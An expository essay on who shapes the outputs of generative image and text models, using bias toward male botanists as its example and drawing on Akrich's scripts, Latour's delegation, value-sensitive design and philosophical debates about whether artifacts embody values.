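# Whose choices shape the output when a user prompts a pretrained generative model

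## How a prompt becomes an output, and who decides what on the way

A pretrained generative model is one that an organisation has already trained on a large collection of data, and that produces new images or text in response to an instruction, called a prompt. Examples include image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and chatbots such as ChatGPT. Before the user types a prompt, other people have collected the training data, written the captions, judged which outputs look good and chosen the default settings. Their choices also shape the result, although the user looks like its author. Engineers, design theorists, ethicists and lawyers now all face the questions of how far each of these people shapes the output and who should answer for it.

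*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025), a study of demographic bias in image models, uses the prompt "a botanist". The prompt names only an occupation, but the picture has to show a person of some apparent age and sex, in some clothes, in a setting such as a greenhouse, laboratory or field, under light from some direction, as a photograph or a drawing. Such a prompt is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open features the output must have.

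Any description of reasonable length leaves some details of a picture open, as Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) point out in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*. A picture of a man counting money in a car needs the banknotes of some country and a steering wheel on one side or the other. It also needs a camera angle, which can change the picture's meaning, as when filmmakers shoot from below to make a person look powerful. Hutchinson and colleagues expect a model to fill in such details using correlations in its training data.

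A system could instead keep the ambiguity in the picture, by drawing a stick figure or a botanist with her back to the viewer, or return a set of pictures that covers the possible readings. Hutchinson and colleagues think the varied set is usually more practical, because many ambiguities in language have no visual equivalent, though someone must then decide what range of botanists to show. A product that returns one definite botanist therefore reflects a design decision.

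### From captioned pictures to a new one

Developers, the organisations that train models and set their defaults, train image models on pictures paired with text. Early datasets took the text from the web, where page authors add a short description, called alt text, for readers who cannot see the image. Many developers now use another model to write the captions.

The trained system has two main parts. A text encoder turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a generator uses that embedding to turn random noise into a picture.

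The best-known text encoder belongs to CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes its training. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for texts, and both map into the same space, so a program can measure how close a picture is to a sentence. Each training step uses a batch of N = 32,768 image-text pairs. The pictures and texts in a batch can be paired in N² ways, about 1.07 billion, of which only N are genuine. Training adjusts the encoders to raise the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings) of the N genuine pairs and to lower it for the other N² − N. After enough steps, the text "a botanist" lies near the kind of picture that people on the web had posted with such words.

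The team selected 400 million pairs by searching for texts that contained any of 500,000 queries, and kept at most about 20,000 pairs per query. The base query list was every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. The visual concepts covered by the dataset therefore depended heavily on what Wikipedia's editors write about.

The generator is trained differently, as Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023) explain for lawyers in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*. Software adds noise to a training picture, step by step, until only static remains. A neural network then learns to remove the noise a little at a time, using the caption as a guide, and training adjusts the network according to how close it comes to the original. To make a new picture, the software starts from random static and applies the network repeatedly, with the prompt in place of the caption. Most current systems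 use a refinement called flow matching, in which the network learns the direction from noise to picture, but generation still begins with noise.

A setting called the guidance scale controls how strongly each step pushes towards the prompt. The network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the software multiplies the difference between them by the guidance scale. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) set the scale to 12 in *i1*, their report on an image model from Princeton University. Users of a finished product may never see this setting.

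Many developers then tune the model on people's judgments of its outputs. Finally, someone builds a product around the model, with a web page or an app, content filters and often a system prompt. A system prompt is a set of instructions from the developer or deployer that the model receives along with the user's prompt. The deployer is the organisation that offers the model to users, and it may also be the developer.

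Park and colleagues write the passage from prompt to picture in two lines:

e = f(u; s)

x = g(e, ε)

Here u is the user's prompt, s the system prompt, f the text encoder, e the resulting embedding, ε random noise, g the generator and x the picture. The user sets u, and the developer or deployer sets s. Training produces f and g, so they reflect the decisions of the developer and of everyone who supplied, selected, captioned or rated data. Software, not a person, draws ε from a random-number generator that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed gives the same noise, so a user whose interface exposes the seed can repeat a picture if everything else stays the same.

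Older systems have no s, so e depends only on u. The s term appeared when developers moved from earlier text encoders, first CLIP and then a language model called T5, to the instruction-following language models that many image systems now use.

Suppose a user keeps "a botanist" and the system prompt fixed, tries a hundred seeds and gets ninety pictures of men. The seed sets the noise, which explains why one picture shows a man and another a woman. But the lopsided ratio has to come from how f, g and s process those words, because the software draws noise in the same way for every prompt.

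Several organisations can shape f and g even when one university team publishes everything, as with the i1 model. Zeng and colleagues trained its generator on eleven public image collections, some of which consist of other models' outputs, including Midjourney's. A model from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote the captions. The text encoder is Google's T5Gemma, and the component that compresses pictures for the generator comes from Black Forest Labs. The Princeton team chose to use these parts but had no say in how their makers trained them. Most developers disclose far less. Zeng and colleagues note that leading image models with downloadable weights often come without their training data, so outsiders cannot tell who curated it.

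### How a text model differs

A text model needs no captions. Developers train it on running text to predict the next word from the words before it (strictly the next token, which may be part of a word). Lee and colleagues give the example of "In the summer, I like to go to the", after which "beach" is more likely than "slopes". To produce an output, the software takes a predicted word, appends it and has the model predict again. The system prompt and the user's prompt stand at the front of the sequence, so the probability of an output with the words x₁ to xₙ is a product:

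P(x₁, …, xₙ | s, u) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | s, u, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The software usually samples each word at random from the likely candidates. In a story about a botanist, one such draw may decide between "he" and "she", and the sentences after it will mostly match. Unlike a picture, a paragraph can also leave out the botanist's age.

After this first training, developers commonly tune a text model on ratings, such as the thumbs-up or thumbs-down users give a chatbot's answers, to make the kinds of answers people rated highly more likely. They tune some image models in a similar way.

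### The people along the way

Lee and colleagues divide the generative AI supply chain into eight stages, which begin long before any model exists, with people writing, drawing and taking photographs. People who put this work on the web are part of the supply chain "whether they would like to be or not". So are the people who wrote alt text for pictures, most of whom were writing for readers of a web page.

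Curators collect, filter, label or rate what web authors put online. The standard example is LAION, the German non-profit whose datasets were used to train Stable Diffusion. According to CTPwiki's catalogue *Objects of interest and necessity*, the schoolteacher Christoph Schuhmann found a way to scrape links to images with alt text and use CLIP to discard those whose text didn't match, for about 5,000 dollars. LAION publishes only links and captions, and whoever trains a model downloads the pictures, so one organisation may select a picture and another copy it. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), an essay on copyright, stresses that curators' choices significantly affect what users can generate. Raters are curators too, and firms such as Scale AI and Mercor supply labelling and rating work to developers.

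A model may be developed and deployed by the same organisation or by different ones. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) observes that OpenAI acts as a research laboratory, model provider and chatbot deployer. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives an example of separate roles: an app that summarises doctors' conversations with patients, which a company could build by further training an existing base model on hospital records.

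Amateurs can also do such further training, or fine-tuning, once a developer releases a model's parameters. On the platform CivitAI, enthusiasts share versions of image models that specialise in a single manga character, along with LoRAs, small add-on files that shift a model's outputs towards a style or subject. CTPwiki points out that hobbyists retrain some components, but that retraining CLIP costs far too much, so their versions keep whatever OpenAI built into it.

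Users come near the end. They choose a product, write and revise prompts, and often pick one of four candidate pictures. The people depicted come last, and they may never use the system. They include people whose photographs are in the training data and people who belong to a group that an output portrays. Hutchinson and colleagues mention that some Indigenous Australian communities have taboos on images of people who have recently died, so an innocent prompt can produce a picture that causes offence.

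| Stage | Decision, for "a botanist" | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Making and posting | Which botanists to photograph or draw, and what to write beside them | Web authors |
| Collecting data | Which pictures and texts to keep | Dataset curators, inside or outside the developer |
| Captioning | Which features of each picture to put into words | Web authors, or a developer that selects and instructs a captioning model |
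| Training | Which text encoder, data mixture and training method to use | Developer, within the limits of parts that other firms made |
| Tuning on ratings | Which pictures count as better | Raters, under the developer's instructions |
| Fine-tuning a released model | Which style or subject to favour | Companies and hobbyists |
| Deployment | System prompt, rewriting, filters, guidance scale | Deployer, often the developer |
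| Prompting | Which words to use, and which result to keep | User |
| Drawing the noise | None | Nobody, unless the user fixes the seed |

The table has no row for the people depicted. In practice, the steps also don't always follow the order of the rows. Developers watch a model's scores during training and may stop to change the data, and pictures that users generate can end up in the next dataset, as Midjourney pictures did in the dataset for i1.

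### Cause, choice and answerability

When a picture turns out badly, three questions are easy to confuse: who caused the flaw, who chose it, and who should answer for it. Legal descriptions of prompting can encourage this confusion. Lee and colleagues set out three ways to describe the relation between user and system in a copyright case. The user may drive the generation while the system responds passively, as a web host does. The system may be the active party, and the user like someone who unwittingly bought a pirated book. Or they may be partners, like a patron who commissions a copy of a painting and the artist who paints it. Lee and colleagues think no description is right for every case, because much depends on the system, the prompt and the marketing. Each description suggests an answer to all three questions at once, although the answers can differ.

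A term in the formula is a cause of a feature in the output if changing that term would have changed the feature. Anyone with enough access can test this by changing one term while keeping most of the others fixed, as Park and colleagues do when they run the same prompts with and without the default system prompt. Most features will have several causes, and these need not add up like shares of a whole. For example, a system prompt that asks for vivid detail may barely change how one model depicts botanists but greatly change how another does.

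Someone has chosen a feature of an output only if they were aware of both the feature and an alternative. When Park and colleagues had a language model expand the words "an agricultural scientist", it described a middle-aged man with a neatly trimmed beard and glasses. The beard presumably came from the model's training data and the request for a fuller description, but probably no one chose it. Developers choose datasets and curators choose filters, but choosing a process doesn't mean choosing everything it produces. A user who looks at four candidate outputs and keeps the bearded one has made a choice about the beard, even though they didn't cause it.

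Someone who answers for a feature owes an explanation, a correction or compensation. This duty can fall on someone who did not choose the feature, as when an employer answers for an employee's mistake. Someone who contributed to the feature can also be free of the duty, such as a photographer who posted a colleague's portrait years before image models existed. When many people contribute to a result, it becomes hard to hold any of them responsible, which writers on computer ethics call the problem of many hands.

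Contracts can also move the duty. Stable Diffusion came from a research group at the University of Munich, LAION and the London company Stability AI. As Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) describe in *Unmaking AI Imagemaking*, its licence lets anyone adapt the model under restrictions on use, which places the burden of responsible use on the user. Accepting the licence gives the user duties, but it doesn't change what caused the beard or whether anyone chose it.

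## Scripts: how assumptions about users are built into objects

Probably nobody chose the agricultural scientist's beard, although people made the training data and wrote the request that led to it. Sociologists of technology encountered the same problem decades earlier with lamps, doors and desktop computers. An engineer who designs a lamp has to make assumptions about its user, such as what repairs they can do and which spare parts they can buy. The finished lamp suits some people and hinders others, sometimes in ways the engineer never intended.

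The French sociologist Madeleine Akrich provided terms for this in "The De-Scription of Technical Objects", in Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992). She argues that designers imagine users with particular tastes, skills and motives, in a particular setting. Inscription is the work of building this picture into the technical content of an object. The resulting script, like a film script, sets out roles, a setting and a framework for action. A prescription is what the object allows, requires or forbids. De-scription is the researcher's work of recovering the script by watching what happens when real people use the object. Some scripts are easy to read, such as that of Akrich's example of a two-handled Angolan hoe, designed for women carrying a child on their back, while others take fieldwork to recover.

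### A lamp that users could not repair

Akrich's main case is a solar lighting kit for less-developed countries. A French government agency wanted to meet a need for lighting abroad and help French solar-cell makers create a market. In Paris, the designers described the kit as a panel, a battery and a lamp. In Africa, Akrich found that several details she had not considered before leaving were causing trouble.

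| Feature of the kit | The designers' reason | What happened in use |
|---|---|---|
| Direct current | Conversion to alternating current would waste power | The contractor banned local electricians, who knew only alternating current and might connect the poles the wrong way round |
| Wires of fixed length | Longer wires would reduce performance | The kit did not fit rooms of different sizes |
| Non-standard plugs | To stop people from tampering | Users could not easily lengthen the wires |
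| Watertight batteries | To make maintenance unnecessary | Shops outside the capital did not stock replacements |
| No separate switch | A switch would let people into the circuit | The only switch was on the lamp, usually out of reach |

Each decision made sense to the engineers. Their customer was the agency, which would give the kits to foreign governments, and they had to promise it that the kits would work under all circumstances. The people who would use the lamps took no part in the negotiation. Akrich concludes that the design allowed only for a docile user, and not for the technicians and shopkeepers who normally help keep equipment running. In an earlier French version of the essay, *Comment décrire les objets techniques?* (1987), she writes that features meant to restrict users ended up repelling them.

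Both versions state that nobody explicitly sought to exclude anyone. The designers meant to keep people's hands out of the circuit, but doing so unintentionally left a household with a dead lamp and no one nearby who could mend it. The makers later said that people had misused the kit, while those who spoke for the users said that the makers had misconceived it.

Solar systems of this kind also had a regulator, which cut off the current when the battery ran low, because deep discharge shortens a battery's life. The designers could have given users a meter and let them plan their consumption, but they did not trust users to put protecting the battery before their own wishes. In French Polynesia, people telephoned the electrician whenever the regulator cut the current while they were watching television. Tired of evening repairs, he added a fused circuit in parallel, so that users could bypass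 the regulator and call him in the morning.

Akrich compares the lighting kits with small generators that an administration in Senegal gave to village youth groups. The groups lent the generators to members and rented them to other villagers, who paid for their own fuel. The fuel tank made renting easy because it separated the purchase price from the running costs and tied each borrower's expense to how much they used. Akrich points out in the French version that manufacturers had designed the generators for other people and other climates, whereas engineers had designed the lighting kits for poor countries. Yet the villagers found a workable way to share the generators, while Akrich saw a danger that no one would use the kits at all. Designing an object for a particular user therefore does not guarantee that it will suit that user.

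### Door closers, seat belts and counter-programmes

Bruno Latour, a sociologist who worked closely with Akrich, studied how people hand moral demands over to things. The main case in his essay in Bijker and Law's collection is the door of a Paris building where historians of science had their offices. Visitors left it open in winter. The historians could try to train every visitor to close it, hire a porter, who would be expensive and might fall asleep, or install a mechanical closer. Latour calls such a transfer of work "delegation." He suggests measuring what a device does by imagining what people would have to do without it.

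Each device for keeping the door shut requires something different of the people who use it. A strong spring slams the door, so visitors have to learn to pass quickly and not to follow one another too closely. A hydraulic piston closes it gently, but takes the energy from whoever pushes it open. The closer's makers solved the problem of slamming, but they made the door harder to use for people with weak arms or full hands. Latour's little nephews and his grandmother could not get in unaided, and people carrying packages struggled too.

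The essay opens with another example, the seat belt. Engineers want the driver of a moving car to wear a belt, a goal Latour calls their programme of action. His own car flashed a light and sounded an alarm until he buckled up, so he had his mechanics disconnect the sensor. Engineers responded with a belt that closes over the driver when the door shuts. Latour calls a user's resistance an "antiprogram", or counter-programme. The label depends on the observer, since a driver who wants to go unbelted could call the engineers' alarm an antiprogram too.

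Akrich and Latour's joint vocabulary, published in the same collection, describes a longer contest, between hotel managers and their guests. Managers want guests to leave their keys at the front desk. Some guests do so when asked, more do when there is a written notice, and most of the rest do when the key ring has a heavy metal weight that they don't want to carry. The manager has built the request into the key ring, and a researcher can put it back into words.

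Latour deliberately writes about hinges and belts as actors, alongside people. Brey (2005) places this view between two others. Realists hold that artifacts have inherent properties, which can include agency. Social constructivists hold that people merely attribute such properties to artifacts, so any agency comes from people's interpretations and behaviour. Latour and his colleagues' approach, actor-network theory, rejects the sharp division between the social and the technical that both sides accept. Latour's observations about the door do not depend on which view is right, because a visitor has to push equally hard against the piston whether or not one calls it an actor.

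### How designers picture the user

Steve Woolgar observed designers for eighteen months while working as a project manager's assistant at a company that made microcomputers, mainly for schools. In his essay in Law's *A Sociology of Monsters* (1991), he argues that the firm was "configuring the user", meaning that the people who built the machine also defined who its users would be and limited what those users could do.

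The company's departments disagreed about who that user was. A woman in technical support recalled that engineers had once expected customers to set up a new machine by typing a long line of characters that an average teacher would find meaningless. When Woolgar offered to act as a naive subject in a usability trial, a colleague told him sharply that no one inside the company could see the machine as a user did. Some people who worked on design doubted that users were worth consulting, since users knew only what was already on the market.

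The trials depended on a picture of the user. The staff who ran them insisted on a machine in its finished case because customers would expect one. Engineers in the same building worked inside open machines all day, but labels on the finished product warned that anyone who broke the seal would lose the guarantee. The user was therefore someone who stayed outside the case and connected things only through the sockets the company provided.

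In other projects, designers consult themselves. Akrich calls this the "I-methodology" in *User Representations* (1995), her chapter on how designers form ideas about users. According to Pixelcharmer's *I-methodology and user participation*, Oudshoorn, Rommes and Stienstra (2004) found it among the designers of Dutch "digital cities", which offered local communities free internet access. The designers relied on personal experience and treated themselves as representative of the users. Designers who work this way can exclude people without thinking about them. For example, a team whose members all read small type easily may use it without considering people with poor eyesight.

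### How much power does a script have?

Critics have objected that the ideas of scripts and configuration overstate designers' power. *Reconfiguring the user*, an ethnography of software projects that involve users throughout development, makes this case against Woolgar. It argues that users' interpretations of what producers give them matter as much as the producers' plans. Designers are also under pressure from their own organisations and from users, and the line between designer and user can shift during a project. Nelly Oudshoorn and Trevor Pinch built their collection *How Users Matter* (2003) around the similar claim that users and technologies shape each other.

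Akrich and Latour had already allowed for much of this. Akrich insists that researchers must move back and forth between the user the designer imagined and the actual user, and in her Polynesian fuse example, a user's complaint changes the installation. Latour remarks that someone can always cross on a red light. Woolgar's theory is more one-sided than his evidence. In one case he reports, a diagram in the manual confused a test subject, and a technical writer who heard about it redrew the diagram for the next draft.

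Some objects, however, make it harder than others for users to depart from the script. Latour needed a mechanic to silence his alarm, and the Polynesian households needed a cooperative electrician, but a villager with a generator could lend it to a neighbour without technical help. A script can therefore matter without determining what people do. It can make some actions harder than others, and leave some people better able to take the harder ones.

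Hindsight is a harder problem, because if a script shows only in use, a researcher who already knows how things turned out can read any outcome back into the object and call it the script. Akrich concedes that one can say what an object did to social relations only after the event. One safeguard is independent evidence of what the designers thought, which she had for the plugs. Another is to observe for longer. Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams, who treat Woolgar's essay as an example of why method matters, want researchers to replace single short studies with linked studies of design and use.

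Experiment is a third safeguard. Akrich and Latour write that a script becomes visible when the object is new or foreign to its users, when it breaks down, when archives preserve its history, or when someone deliberately disrupts the routine. Deliberate disruption is slow and often impractical with a door or a lighting kit, but anyone with access to a generative model can change one word of a prompt and run it a thousand times.

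### Does a trained model have a script?

The product around a model certainly has a script. The art historian Benjamin Zweig typed what he considered a straightforward prompt into the image generator NightCafe, and the site refused it. He titled his essay after the refusal message, *This Prompt Contains Prohibited Words*. Someone had presumably decided which words to block, with some idea of the people who might type them. As Akrich and Latour would expect, Zweig discovered the rule when his ordinary use of the product failed.

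The model itself is a harder case. An engineer wanted doors to close gently and designed a piston to do it, but no engineer writes a line of code that makes botanists male. As Emanuele Arielli puts it in *On Vector Agency*, a philosophical chapter on generative images, a model's output does not come from "a fixed script written line by line by a programmer". Yet the contrast with the door closer is less clean than it looks, because the closer's makers did not set out to defeat Latour's grandmother either. Both in doors and in models, one can sort features by how they relate to people's choices:

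(a) Someone chose the feature, knowing of an alternative. Examples include the non-standard plugs, a generator's list of blocked words, and an instruction in its system prompt.

(b) The feature is an unchosen by-product of a choice, but someone in the chooser's position could have foreseen it. A piston that draws its energy from visitors will trouble the weakest of them. A developer that trains on pictures in which most botanists are men can expect the model to produce mostly male botanists, since Hutchinson and colleagues have warned that models fill gaps with correlations from their data. A data filter built to one man's taste will favour certain styles, including some he never thought about.

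(c) Nobody chose the feature or could reasonably have foreseen it. The generator's manufacturer can hardly have expected the fuel tank to support a rental business run by teenagers in Senegal. Model features that vary from one training run to the next are good candidates for this category.

Whether an output was foreseeable depends on how specifically one describes it. Few people could have predicted a neatly trimmed beard on an agricultural scientist, but it was much easier to predict that a language model would add stereotyped details when given only an occupation. Anyone who calls a flaw unforeseeable should therefore specify the level of detail they mean.

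Features also move between the headings as people learn more about them. Before anyone has tested for a bias, it may belong under (c). Once researchers publish a test, other developers can expect the bias in similar models, which puts it under (b). If a developer finds the bias in its own model, has a workable remedy and releases the model unchanged, it has made a choice about the bias. De-scription can thus change what people can answer for, even when the model stays the same.

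### Which parts of the theory need intention

Inscription requires a designer whose assumptions about the user went into the object. Those assumptions may be tacit. Woolgar allows that people may design for a reader implicitly or even unconsciously, and the I-methodology works best when no one notices it. Designers also don't have to intend each effect of what they inscribe. Everything under (a) and the choices behind (b) meet this requirement, but (c) does not.

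Neither prescription nor de-scription requires intention. Prescription concerns only what an object allows, demands or forbids. In de-scription, Akrich studies exclusion "whether or not this exclusion is deliberate", and she writes that people may or may not act out a script as the designer intended. A researcher can therefore investigate a model's regularities without knowing where they came from, but cannot take a regularity as proof that somebody wanted it.

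Akrich's essay uses "script" to mean both the product of inscription and the framework within which people act. The two meanings stay close in the lighting kit she describes, because a few engineers chose the parts and could explain why. But a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures can also frame what people do through patterns that nobody deliberately built in. It is clearer to reserve "script" for assumptions that someone built in, and to call the rest regularities until there is evidence of who chose what.

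Akrich's objects also direct what users do, while a model's regularities mostly concern what its pictures contain. These regularities still make indirect demands on users. Someone who is content with a male botanist can type two words and stop, but someone who wants a woman has to notice the pattern and add a word. As with the heavy door, the extra work falls on only some people. The pictures can also disadvantage people who never use the system, such as the women botanists they leave out, and Akrich's vocabulary, which is mainly about users, is less useful for discussing them.

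### Recent work on generative models

Arielli and Venturini (2023) both apply Latour's ideas to generative AI, though they draw more on his idea of networks than on Akrich's idea of scripts. Arielli describes a trained model as the residue of countless human decisions, from labelling pictures to choosing an architecture. These decisions push its outputs in certain directions. If a user asks for a garden in the style of Impressionism, Monet's many paintings may pull the picture towards water lilies. Venturini argues that no AI exists apart from the people and machines that support it, so the idea of a system that breaks free from its makers is a myth.

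Both accounts correct the impression that a model acts alone. But human decisions can produce a regularity that nobody decided on. Monet chose to paint water lilies, but he did not choose how an image generator would draw a garden a century later. Arielli's picture of many forces explains why such an output has no single author. Separating a developer's deliberate filter from an accident of training also requires the distinction between (a), (b) and (c).

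Dondero's (2025) method is closer to de-scription, although her field is semiotics, the study of signs. She holds that an image generator's logic is partly hidden from its users, so the analyst has to reconstruct it from the outputs. Park and colleagues' comparison of outputs with and without a system prompt is an example of such a reconstruction in which the researcher also controls an input.

Akrich would still object that a study of outputs alone leaves out the users. A researcher who writes a list of test prompts is imagining a user, much as the engineers in Paris did. If the prompts are all in English, or all name occupations, the researcher learns little about people who write in Yoruba or ask for pictures of a wedding. Staff who test a model with whatever prompts occur to them are using the I-methodology. To find out which regularities hinder people, someone has to watch what users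 ask for, what they accept and where they give up.

Users of image models also have counter-programmes. If a deployer blocks certain words, a user can try a synonym, and the deployer can then lengthen the list, as the hotel manager added a weight to the key. Hobbyists who train add-on files for released models go further and change the outputs themselves, somewhat as the electrician did with his fuse. Users of a closed product can use only prompts and the settings the deployer offers.

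## Value-sensitive design and the dispute over whether objects carry values

Akrich looked mainly at users, but a system can also harm people who never use it. Value-sensitive design is a method for taking such people into account while designers can still change the system. The standard account, *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2006), defines a value as anything that a person or group considers important in life. This includes everyday things such as morning tea, but the paper concentrates on values with moral weight, such as privacy, fairness and informed consent.

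The method also raises the philosophical question of whether an object that successfully promotes the value its designers intended carries that value itself, or whether only people have values. The question is especially awkward for trained models, because nobody intended much of what they do.

### How the method works

In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom a system affects, which values are at stake and what each value means. In an empirical investigation, they study people through interviews, surveys, experiments or observation. In a technical investigation, they study the technology itself to find out how an existing design helps or hinders a value, or to build a design that supports the value better. They go back and forth between these investigations, since the results of one can change the others.

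An early project dealt with cookies, the small files that websites store in a visitor's browser. The researchers broke informed consent into five conditions: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and a clear opportunity to refuse. They checked five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer against these conditions. The browsers had improved, but in 1999 a newly installed one still accepted every cookie without telling the user, just as in 1995. The team then built cookie controls into the Mozilla browser. While evaluating them, it added a sixth condition, minimal distraction, because people who get too many consent requests may start to answer without thinking.

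Friedman and colleagues call people who interact with a system or its output direct stakeholders, and everyone else it affects indirect stakeholders. Patients are indirect stakeholders in a records system that doctors and insurers use. In one project, researchers studied whether a large screen showing live video of a fountain outside could replace an office window. The camera also filmed people walking past the fountain, so the researchers surveyed 750 of them and interviewed 30. More women than men worried about their privacy, regardless of whether one person or millions would see the pictures.

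The method's website, *About VSD*, also separates designers' own values from those that the technology explicitly supports and those that stakeholders hold. UrbanSim, a program that predicts how a city will grow under different policies, shows why this is useful. Its developers committed it to fairness, accountability and democracy, but stakeholders disagreed about much else. Some wanted walkable neighbourhoods, and others wanted space for businesses to expand. Whatever the developers preferred, they decided that the program should not favour any of these views in advance. This required a finer map than modelling cars alone, because the program had to treat walking fairly as a means of transport.

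### A short conceptual investigation of an image generator

Suppose a company plans to offer an image generator to school textbook publishers, whose editors will type prompts such as "a botanist". Following Friedman and colleagues, the generator's designers would list the stakeholders, how each group might gain or lose, and the values involved.

| Stakeholders | Possible gain | Possible harm | Values |
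|---|---|---|---|
| Editors who write prompts (direct) | Cheap pictures made to order | Extra work when the default picture does not suit them | Autonomy, usability |
| Pupils who see the pictures (direct) | Better-illustrated books | A narrow idea of who can become a botanist | Freedom from bias, welfare |
| Groups whom the pictures portray or leave out (indirect) | Recognition | Stereotypes or absence | Freedom from bias, identity |
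| People in the training photographs (indirect) | Few, unless they use the generator | Use of their likeness without their agreement | Privacy, informed consent |
| Artists whose work is in the training data (indirect) | Possibly a wider audience for their style | Imitation and lost commissions | Ownership, welfare |

The same person can appear in several rows, such as an illustrator who uses the generator and whose drawings helped to train it. Because the list of stakeholders could be almost endless, Friedman and colleagues suggest giving priority to indirect stakeholders whom the system affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. Artists who may lose their income meet the first criterion, and women, whom generated pictures of scientists may leave out, meet the second.

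The designers then have to say what each value means. Freedom from bias could mean that the share of women in the pictures matches their share of working botanists or of the population, or that every set of pictures a user requests includes both sexes. A generator can meet one of these standards and fail another, so the designers have to choose between them before they can test for bias.

Some values will conflict. A model needs pictures of people with a rare disability to draw them well, but those people may not want their photographs in a dataset. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to treat such conflicts as constraints on the design, and usually not as either/or choices. The company could, for example, pay volunteers for photographs. But no design will satisfy both an artist who wants nobody to imitate her style and an editor who wants images in that style.

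An empirical investigation would test these guesses. For *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan interviewed 14 Stable Diffusion users from twelve countries about its pictures of people of their own gender and nationality. Participants reported stereotypes and felt that the pictures left out people like them. The team also had 133 crowdworkers choose 20 of 50 pictures of "a person" and arrange them by how well they matched expectations. The picture that most often came near the top ranked only 40th in similarity to the model's other pictures, so the model's most typical faces were not the ones people expected. The model dates from 2022 and newer ones may do better, but a designer could repeat the study with any of them.

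### Do objects have values, or only people?

Friedman and colleagues hold an "interactional" view: an object's properties make some values easier to realise and others harder, but the result also depends on what people do with it. They reject both the idea that designers fix an object's values for good and the idea that society alone supplies them. A screwdriver can serve as a pry bar but makes a poor pillow. An online calendar that shows everyone's appointments makes it easier to hold colleagues to account but leaves them little privacy.

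The philosopher Joseph Pitt denies that objects carry values. In his chapter *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014), he argues that values belong to people, who act on them when they make choices. He discusses the overpasses that the planner Robert Moses built on Long Island. According to a well-known story, Moses made them too low for buses in order to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from the beaches. Pitt argues that inspecting an overpass can reveal its height but not racism, which, if the story is true, belonged to Moses. He adds that many people make decisions about any object, so if each decision left a value behind, saying that the object carries values would tell us very little.

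Pitt can accept that a low bridge stops buses, whatever anyone thinks of it. His opponents must therefore explain what the word "value" adds to a description of the designer's motives and the bridge's effects. Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes answer that it can tell us whether an object gives people a reason to use or protect it. They distinguish the value that designers intended from the value that people realise in practice. Between the two is the embodied value, which requires that:

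1. designers designed the object for the value;
2. using the object properly promotes or respects the value; and
3. it does so because they designed it for that value.

A sea dike embodies safety because engineers built it to prevent floods and it does. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, because it fails to help patients as its makers intended. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing, because nobody designed it for that purpose.

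Van de Poel and Kroes place embodied value between what designers intend and what happens in use. They need this middle category because a pacemaker designed with good intentions may still not work, and outcomes depend partly on luck and misuse. For example, a single crash in unusual conditions does not prove that a car is unsafe. Embodied value concerns what the design itself contributes, and engineers can try to assess it before anyone uses the product.

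In *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?* (2020), Michael Klenk objects to the first condition because outsiders often cannot find out what designers intended, and so cannot tell which values an object embodies. He adds that the values we find in an object can change even though the designers' past intentions cannot. Klenk relies instead on affordances, the actions that an object makes more likely in given circumstances. On his account, an object embodies a value if we have reason to value what it affords.

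Van de Poel replies that an account without intentions attributes too many values to objects. People can misuse almost anything, so the bread knife would embody killing. Brey (2009), who defends the idea of embedded values, avoids this result without appealing to designers' intentions. He looks for consequences that recur across an object's central uses. Petrol cars pollute on ordinary journeys, whatever their designers intended, whereas people rarely kill with bread knives. Brey's test still requires a judgment about which uses are central, but researchers can observe how people use an object more easily than they can discover what its designers intended.

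### What these views imply for learned behaviour

Suppose an image generator has three versions. In the first, the developer's system prompt asks for a variety of people, and the model follows the instruction. In the second, the model ignores it. The third has no such instruction, and its model has learned to draw botanists as men, although nobody wanted this.

| Case | Pitt | Van de Poel and Kroes | Klenk |
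|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction works | The developer values variety, but the product has no values | The product embodies freedom from bias | The product embodies freedom from bias, because varied pictures are easier to get |
| Model ignores instruction | The developer values variety | The developer intended freedom from bias, but the product does not embody it | The instruction makes no difference to the product's values |
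| Unwanted male default | People may hold biased values, but the model has none | The product does not embody bias, but fails to embody freedom from bias | The product embodies a bad value, because it makes male botanists likelier |

The male default is hard for Pitt to explain. He can trace a value in Moses's bridge back to Moses, but perhaps none of the photographers, captioners and engineers behind the model believed that botanists should be men. If so, there is no hidden value to find, yet the pattern still affects pupils and women botanists. Pitt can call it a harmful effect, which is accurate but leaves open who should have prevented it.

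Van de Poel considers a recommender system that keeps leading people into filter bubbles, although its designers meant only to serve customers. He argues that when a harm occurs systematically, designers are obliged to redesign the system for the opposite value, though he does not say that the system embodies untruth. A developer that has found the male default in its model has the same obligation.

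Learned behaviour can also embody a value in van de Poel and Kroes's sense. If a developer wants a chatbot to be polite, has raters reward polite answers and thereby gets a polite chatbot, the case meets all their conditions, even though no engineer wrote the polite sentences. The developer aimed at the behaviour and chose the training for that reason. Klenk's and Brey's approaches suit outsiders better, since anyone with access to a model can count the male botanists in its output, but few people can read a developer's internal plans. Still, as with "script", the term "embodied" is clearest when reserved for values that someone designed for.

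Van de Poel extends the account from single objects to whole AI systems, including the people who operate them and the rules they follow. Such a system embodies a value if it promotes that value because someone designed some of its components to do so. For example, an image product may embody safety through its content filter even though its generator does not, so someone who downloads only the generator gets a component that does not embody safety.

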